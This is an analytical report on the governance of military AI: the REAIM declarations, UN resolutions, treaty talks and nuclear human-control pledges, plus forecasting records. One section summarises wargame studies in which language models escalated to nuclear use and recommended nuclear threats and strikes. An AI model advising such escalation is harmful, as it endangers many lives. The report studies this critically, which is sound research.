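China's main objection in Seoul was to wording on human involvement in nuclear weapons decisions, according to Just Security. That objection can't fully explain why China declined to join the declaration in A Coruña, because the Pathways to Action contain no such wording. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports one analyst's view that China is catching up in military AI and wants to keep its freedom to develop it. The analyst adds that both countries worry that rivals will sign and then cheat, since compliance is hard to verify. This is plausible, but it isn't an official Chinese statement.

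The clearest official American reasoning concerns the United Nations. In their *Explanation of vote* from autumn 2025, American diplomats promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN. A few months later in A Coruña, the United States declined to endorse the REAIM text, which states had negotiated outside the UN and which gave the UN no control. Hostility to the UN therefore does not explain the American decision. Delegates there told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

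The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible limits and the fear of falling behind. The comparison fits limits on faster weapons better than it fits the A Coruña text, which mainly asks for measures, such as testing, that help a state whatever its rivals do. Governments that refuse even these measures may worry more about what the process could lead to than about the document itself.

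#### The Global Commission

The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) at the first summit to give the process expert advice. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), came out in September 2025. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) summarises its central idea as being that developers should build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout a system's life. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma.

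The commission made five core recommendations, but RSIS finds only two in the A Coruña text: to base military AI on law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that keep people responsible for it. States left out the other three, which called for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

The forum and the network would have cost relatively little and kept the work going between summits. Without them, the process depends on a country volunteering to host the next summit. The summit in A Coruña ended without any sign that another would follow.

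### The UN resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

Only 31 states replied, compared with the 73 that answered a similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) think states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to discuss them. Most governments may therefore not have settled views on decision-support software, although some of it is already in wide use.

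The Assembly voted on two relevant resolutions on 1 December 2025:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

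The United States had voted for both resolutions a year earlier, but its diplomats now argued that the one on military AI could be a first step towards "centralized control" over the technology. That resolution's only firm decision was to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states as well as companies and campaigners. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, adds that UN disarmament staff were to summarise the talks for the General Assembly that autumn.

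The 167 votes are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because voting for a three-day discussion requires almost nothing of a government. The A Coruña text, which calls for changes in how governments buy and test weapons, has just over a quarter as many supporters.

### Voluntary norms or a treaty

Supporters of voluntary norms argue that states can improve their practice now, while diplomats are still debating law. In their view, officials compare methods, more armed forces adopt them, and in time these practices become expectations that a treaty can build on. Steene and Jenks call the Political Declaration important, but only a first step. In 2024, CNAS called it a blueprint for a growing consensus that would make the use of AI safer and more stable. The United States later voted against the UN resolutions and declined the A Coruña text.

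Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, thinks such declarations hinder that goal. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranks the American commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed. The campaign also notes that the announcement came a week before a conference in Costa Rica where Latin American and Caribbean leaders were expected to call for treaty negotiations. The timing has an innocent explanation, since the Dutch summit was held the week of the announcement. But the campaign's worry is reasonable, because a government that has signed a declaration can tell its voters that it has dealt with the problem.

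Critics also object that voluntary norms bind only the states that accept them, but the same is true of treaties, as the one on landmines showed. A treaty's advantage is the legal duty it places on members, which is harder for a new government to drop. The American reversal within a single year is a good argument for making commitments legally binding.

#### Do declarations take the place of a treaty?

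In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that wanted to move towards negotiating a new instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it should be legally binding. Of the 45 states that later endorsed the voluntary A Coruña text, 22 were in this group, including France, Germany and Pakistan. This suggests that about half of the endorsers wanted negotiations as well as a voluntary text.

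This is not conclusive, because governments that care about the subject are likely to sign every text on it, and without REAIM some of the other 23 might have pushed harder for a treaty. The critics' argument fits the United States better, because it promoted its own declaration while resisting new law. But it has since moved away from voluntary texts without moving closer to a treaty.

#### The treaty talks

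The main obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons is probably that states negotiate by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has worked on the issue since 2017. Many states support banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest, but they disagree about which weapons belong in which category.

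States also disagree about how to define autonomous weapons. India, Japan and Singapore want to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. They fear that leaving out "identify" would extend the definition to guided missiles, which have been in service for decades. Britain, Switzerland and most others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word would narrow the talks too much. Bruun and colleagues think such disputes reflect what each state wants to keep out of a future agreement.

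The group's mandate ran until 2026, and the convention's review conference that November was the natural time to begin negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument. They agreed only to keep talking and made no firm commitment to limit the weapons, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026).

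States that want a treaty could now negotiate one in the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or outside the UN, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. Either way, the United States and Russia would probably not join. Like Directive 3000.09, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out targeting software such as Maven. The voluntary texts are better on this point because they cover decision support, so governments could reasonably want both a treaty and the voluntary texts.

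### Have the declarations changed national rules?

The most useful evidence would be a procurement rule, legal review or military manual that cites one of the declarations and differs from its predecessor. Clear examples are hard to find. CISSM records that South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described to the 2024 meeting how they were developing policies to implement the Political Declaration's principles. That is encouraging, but a government that has endorsed a text has good reason to present its existing plans as a response to it.

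In several cases, national policy clearly influenced the declarations rather than the other way round. Steene and Jenks illustrate the measure on senior oversight with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose first version is 11 years older than the declaration. The measure on bias comes from an ethical principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Britain created its Responsible AI Senior Officers in 2024, two years before the A Coruña text recommended a similar post. Neither country had to change anything to comply. Legal reviews are also poor evidence of the declarations' effect, because many states already have a duty to review new weapons under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

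Researchers looking for an effect should start with endorsing states that had no policy on military AI in 2023. If many of them wrote one soon after signing, and similar states that didn't sign were less likely to, that would suggest that the declarations had some effect. Researchers can also easily count how many endorsing states have published information about implementation, as they promised to do.

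Before the strike on the school in Minab, the United States had agreed, by endorsing the Political Declaration, to train people who use AI or approve its use not to trust it too readily. If over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, this commitment did not prevent it. The declaration also gives the other endorsing states no right to ask what training the officers had received or to see what Maven displayed.

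## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

At the REAIM summit in Seoul, China objected to wording on human control of nuclear weapons, and the A Coruña text contained no such wording. Yet *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use these weapons. AI has never caused a nuclear war, so nobody can compare the harm before and after a pledge. Researchers can, however, check what the pledges cover and how AI models behave when asked for advice in an invented nuclear crisis.

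### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Militaries could use AI in four parts of nuclear command: early warning, decision support, communications and launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader who wants to respond before it lands has only minutes to decide.

Warning software that compares satellite and radar data could spot a launch sooner and reject more false alarms. But engineers can't train it on real nuclear attacks between major powers, because there haven't been any. The rarity of attacks also makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a system detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then about 1%:

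0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

If AI reduces false alarms to one day in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 9%. That is a large improvement, but ten out of eleven alarms are still false. The improvement could even make war more likely if officers begin to trust the system too much. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would be so small. An officer whose software had been right for years might be less willing to overrule it.

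Advisers could use AI to summarise intelligence, predict the enemy's response and compare options. At best, it would suggest a way out of the crisis that exhausted people had overlooked. But a summary always leaves something out, and a leader with ten minutes to decide can't check what is missing.

AI could help defend the networks that carry orders, so that leaders have less reason to launch early for fear of being cut off. But if the software shuts down a link because it suspects an intruder, commanders may mistake the lost connection for the start of an attack.

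Automating the launch would be the most extreme step. The argument for it is that a state need not fire at the first warning if its retaliation is certain even after its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose, although by most accounts a small crew still had to take the last step. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because people have less control. A state could therefore benefit from automating its launch, or from falsely claiming that it had.

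### The written pledges

| Date | Who | Form | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Defence AI Strategy | Britain's nuclear weapons, however it uses AI in its strategic systems |
| July 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All actions critical to informing a decision to use nuclear weapons or carrying it out |
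| November 2024 | China, United States | Each government's summary of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

None of these pledges is a treaty. The joint paper by Britain, France and the United States is the strongest of the national pledges because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. But it doesn't define "critical", so a government could argue that an officer who glances at a screen is in control. The United States put almost the same sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023, then dropped it that November, presumably to attract more states.

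Biden and Xi's wording covers much less, but theirs is the only case in the table where two rivals made the same statement about nuclear weapons.

#### The UN vote

Mexico proposed the UN resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the eight states that voted against it in committee: Argentina, Britain, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The broader resolution on military AI received 167 votes the same day.

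Britain, France and the United States opposed a demand for human control that closely resembles their own pledge. This does not necessarily mean that they want to automate anything. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) finds it unsurprising that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, but values the resolution as a platform for further talks. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, is more cautious and sees rivalry and uneven commitments as limiting what the resolution can achieve.

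### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China had already discussed military AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to the next attempt. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The talks had taken place by 24 September, when Roytburg (2026) described them in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

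Xi was visiting Washington that week. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments then published short statements about further talks, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI. The two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or armed forces. China's summary of the leaders' talks added that AI should be "always under human control", as Stan (2026) reported in *'Always under human control'*. That phrase covers all AI and is too general to establish what a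 missile force may automate.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent made the more specific claim, telling CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose to attack a truck by itself could break the first rule without breaking the second. Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons in either version. A nuclear strike presumably counts as a major operation, but even then the leaders would have said less about nuclear weapons than Biden and Xi did in 2024.

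Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The two presidents could explain it when they next meet, which is due to be at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

#### The incident channel

An incident channel could be very useful in some crises. If American software malfunctioned and began probing a Chinese military network, officials in Washington could call Beijing, explain the fault and say when they expected to stop the probing. But an attacker would send the same message. Beijing would be more likely to believe it if the same officials had reported smaller faults honestly before, which is a good reason for the regular contact that Kelly and colleagues want.

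The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the phone, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972 for encounters at sea. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support is not enough without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, and warns that the result would otherwise be "a channel rather than a process". A finance minister can reasonably lead talks on chips or cyberattacks, but a channel meant for nuclear false alarms also needs the officers who run the warning systems. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place or whether the channel is working.

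### What a human decision leaves out

A president's staff could use AI to combine sensor reports, estimate the chance that an attack is real and list possible responses. The system might put the chance at 97% and list three options, all of them nuclear strikes. If the president picked one, a human would have made the decision, as Biden and Xi's wording requires, but the software would have supplied the reason for it and left out any non-nuclear response.

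A better test is whether the president would have chosen differently with different software. If so, the software had some control over the outcome, even if a person gave the order. The joint pledge of 2022 comes closest to covering this problem. The strike on the school in Minab shows why this problem matters, since a person may well have approved that target too.

The pledges also don't cover conventional software that finds a rival's missiles. Such software could tempt the rival to fire first, even if people on both sides make every decision.

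### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

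Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Results by model were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from a small sample. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so one appearance changes a percentage by about seven points. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident after it had chosen a slightly less extreme action. Gemini chose all-out war once.

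GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in every appearance with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. Still, a ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

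No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling, but the rules probably explain much of it. Each turn, the player who took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne answers a similar criticism by noting that the models behaved very differently under the same conditions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would be as aggressive in a game that rewarded compromise.

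#### Single questions

Jensen and colleagues at the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

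The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because the 2% is a share of answers and the 95% is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns and had two players, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). Payne's rules and the build-up of hostility over many turns may explain much of the remaining difference.

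The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same model the same question and get very different advice. But consistency alone would not make a model safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

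Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model works in can change its advice. Nine models advised an invented country on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch almost every time in both languages. In a further test with English prompts, telling Claude to reason in Japanese instead of English reduced its launch recommendations from 93% to 37%. The scenario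 was designed to make launching the winning move, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute rates.

Earlier experiments had similar results. According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and others found in 2024 that most models escalated in wargames among invented nations, often suddenly and, in rare cases, to the point of using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The more capable models used in the newer studies still escalate.

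#### From games to real advice

The main objection to all these experiments is that officials would not use a model this way. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use. An adviser is more likely to ask for a summary of 200 intelligence reports than for a choice between five levels of force. A model may also respond differently to an obvious game than to a real crisis. Touchent presented the problem as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

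Because of this objection, "95%" can't be read as the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. It is a weaker objection to the findings on deadlines, wording and repeated questions, because real advice would also depend on these. If the language of a model's reasoning changes its recommendations, it may also change how the model summarises evidence, although none of these studies tested that.

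A more useful experiment would give experienced officers the same simulated crisis with and without AI help, and compare what they decide. Some of the AI summaries would contain deliberate errors, so that researchers could count how many the officers catch. Jensen and colleagues also recommend studying people and models together, and collecting experts' answers to their scenarios for comparison. A high rate of nuclear threats is difficult to judge without a human comparison.

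### Whether the pledges changed any plans

The pledges mostly seem to record existing practice. Britain, France and the United States described their joint commitment as long-standing policy, and leaders rarely want to hand their most important power to a machine. There is no clear public example of a state cancelling or redesigning a nuclear system because of a pledge. States could have made such changes in secret, but these governments would most likely have kept the launch decision in human hands without the pledges.

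A pledge could still matter later, when a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike begins to consider automatic retaliation. States with small or vulnerable arsenals are the most likely to be tempted. North Korea, which has made no pledge, passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law shows how the fear of losing leaders can push a state towards automation, though it doesn't necessarily mean that a machine would launch the missiles.

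### What verification would need

No nuclear power would let a rival examine its command software, because the rival would learn how to attack it. Even after an honest inspection, the owner could install a new version the next day.

The launch step would be easier to check. A state could use training equipment to show foreign observers that a launch requires physical actions by two people. This would make the promise specific, though it would not rule out a hidden automatic system elsewhere.

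The information that reaches a leader is much harder to check. States could begin by publishing their rules for handling it. A rule might require a human team to assess the raw sensor data before seeing the AI's conclusion. Observers could then watch crews follow the rule in an exercise with invented data, but they would learn little about how crews would act in a real emergency, when they have ten minutes and the AI has already finished its analysis.

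For this reason, giving leaders more time may help more than a better pledge about AI. A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate doesn't have to act on a warning it can't check. Rivals can partly observe whether a state has this ability, for instance by estimating how many of its missile submarines are at sea.

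## How accurate forecasts of military technology and of AI have been

Researchers can check old predictions about weapons and computers and count how many came true. They can't score forecasts about a nuclear crisis that hasn't happened, but the results for past predictions give some idea of how often a ministry can expect to notice the right dangers.

### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 predictions that American writers made in the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The predictions come from a magazine article, a think tank report, an Army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Two examples are that a robotic vehicle would serve as a scout and that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets.

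Ten senior Army scientists independently scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A prediction scored 1 if, anywhere in the world, the technology had passed its qualifying tests, gone on sale or entered service, even as an experiment. The technology did not have to be common or proven useful in war. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually took the prevailing view and gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

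The average score was 0.76. Statements about information technology, such as sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology, such as vehicles, armour and guns, averaged 0.65. An earlier study that Kott and Perconti cite found a similar gap in predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of the rest. The better record on information technology is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to forecast AI.

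Another study they cite, by Fye and colleagues, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a device would exist in 2020, and a company began selling it in 1999. Kott and Perconti would give this forecast full marks. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they required the event to fall within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, here roughly 2013 to 2027. The lenient rule is good enough for a planner who wants to know what an enemy might own by 2020, but not for one deciding when to buy a defence against it.

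#### What the score leaves out

Some of the 81 statements were easy predictions, such as that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti also had to drop predictions that were too vague to score, such as a "growing role of information", and whole works that gave no clear date. One such work was Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 study of the "military-technical revolution", which they considered prescient. Krepinevich wrote it for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, so the date requirement excluded the kind of work that senior officials rely on for long-range warnings.

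Precise predictions are probably easier to get right, because people can be precise about equipment that engineers are already building. Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all discussion of strategy. Their score of 0.76 therefore measures only the accuracy of equipment forecasts, and a ministry can't use it to judge how often anyone foresaw a danger between states.

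Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasts missed. If ten important technologies appeared by 2020 and the forecasters had predicted six of them, the other four would not lower the score. They acknowledge this, and consider a missed technology just as serious as a wrong prediction.

#### O'Hanlon's review of his own predictions

O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of the statements in that study, more than any other source. In it he had also rated how much 29 technologies would improve between 2000 and 2020. A "moderate" advance meant an improvement of perhaps 20% at most, a "high" one meant 50–100%, and a "revolutionary" one meant that forces could do things they could not even attempt before. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, went through the list again:

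| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

He left 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged and gave himself an A-minus. That grade is generous, because he revised all eight of his "high" ratings. Seven of those technologies, including biological sensors and nonlethal weapons, advanced more slowly than he expected, and the eighth, robotics, advanced faster.

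Counting correct ratings is a poor way to measure whether a forecaster noticed the most important changes. A forecaster who rated all 29 technologies "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, five more than O'Hanlon did, but would have missed computer hardware, computer software and robotics, the three that changed most. O'Hanlon picked out the two computer technologies but not robotics.

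O'Hanlon thinks his other large miss was cybersecurity. He expected computers to improve very quickly, but did not foresee how carelessly armed forces would build them into everything, which gave hackers a way in. He suspects this was "the most consequential development of all" in those two decades. He thinks single technologies are fairly easy to forecast, but that it is much harder to forecast how organisations will combine and use them. Most strategic AI risks depend on this harder kind of forecast. A forecaster could correctly predict how capable AI models become and still miss what happens when two rivals connect them to their warning systems.

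His method also depends on how slowly armed forces buy equipment. Many weapons take 20 years to develop, so an analyst can foresee much of what is coming by visiting today's laboratories. AI companies release new models every few months, so visiting one would give far less notice.

### The US intelligence community's tournament

The best evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams recruited thousands of volunteers to give probabilities on about 500 questions, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. Most questions closed within a year.

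IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). Lower scores are better, so the Brier score heavily penalises forecasts that are confident and wrong.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so much better than the other teams that IARPA stopped funding them after two years. Tetlock and Mellers assigned volunteers to different conditions at random, so they could tell fairly reliably what helped:

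- Less than an hour of training in probability made forecasts roughly 10% more accurate.
- People who discussed questions in teams did better than people who worked alone.
- The most accurate 2% of each year's volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, stayed accurate in later years when they worked together in teams of their own.

The project also gained accuracy by combining forecasts. It averaged them, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the average closer to 0 or 100%. It made this last adjustment because when ten people with different information each say 70%, their combined information usually justifies more than 70%.

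A defence ministry could copy all of this cheaply. It would help least with noticing new dangers, because tournament organisers write the questions, and analysts earn no credit for worrying about a danger the questions don't cover.

### AI forecasts made in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about AI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on difficult tests. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to the results AI achieved:

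| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. The rapid improvement of language models caused all four results, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, which suggests that the error did not come simply from pessimism about technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, and they expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

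Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individually, neither did better than two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. A ministry could reasonably start from the trend and ask its analysts to justify any departure from it.

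The experts had given the four results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had become roughly as good at forecasting as professional forecasters, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists at 1%, and experts put it at 9%. The question is still open. Both estimates now look too low, though the outcome depends on Bostrom's judgement.

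A defence ministry that relied on the superforecasters' estimates in 2022 would have overestimated by many years how long it had. The experts' estimates would have been a better guide, but the experts also considered rapid progress unlikely. Even a 25% chance should have been enough to start work, because preparing for such a danger takes years.

### AI systems as forecasters

Wilson's figures come from the forecasting website Metaculus, which regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the summer of 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The AI team's result depended heavily on using only the best systems, since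 a team of all 274 fell about 12 points behind.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, reached a similar conclusion on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the winning team in the IARPA tournament, disagrees. It argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI system that relies on market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news. It also says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right to warn that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

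Typical Metaculus questions close within a few months. One from the spring was about how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Forecasters can compare that quarter with many earlier ones, and they soon learn the answer. For a question about whether AI will upset the nuclear balance by 2050, they lack a similar record and may not learn the answer for decades.

Scores on short-range forecasts also barely distinguish between people who disagree about rare disasters. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an AI-driven nuclear crisis at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. After a year without a crisis, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both nearly perfect. But over 30 years, their estimates imply about a 3% and a 26% chance of a crisis, which would justify very different budgets.

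In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks. A ministry therefore can't settle an argument about catastrophic AI risk by asking whichever person or AI system did best on last year's questions. AI forecasters could still be very useful for routine work, because they can update their forecasts on hundreds of short-range questions every day.

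### False alarms

Even a good scan raises many false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate risks are real, and that a scan catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest:

- Real risks flagged: 0.8 × 5 = 4
- False alarms: 0.2 × 95 = 19

The scan raises 23 alarms, but only 4 of them (about 17%) point to real risks, and it misses one other real risk. An official who investigates three of the alarms at random has a 55% chance of finding nothing real, and may well stop reading the scans.

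If each investigation costs £1 million and early action on a real risk saves £20 million, investigating all 23 of the scan's alarms costs £23 million and saves £80 million, because four of the alarms are real. At this rate of false alarms, the scan is worth using as long as early action on a real risk saves at least about six times the cost of an investigation.

Catching more of the real risks would do little to restore the official's trust. If the scan caught all five, 21% of its 24 alarms would be real. Halving the rate of false alarms instead would raise that share to about 30%.

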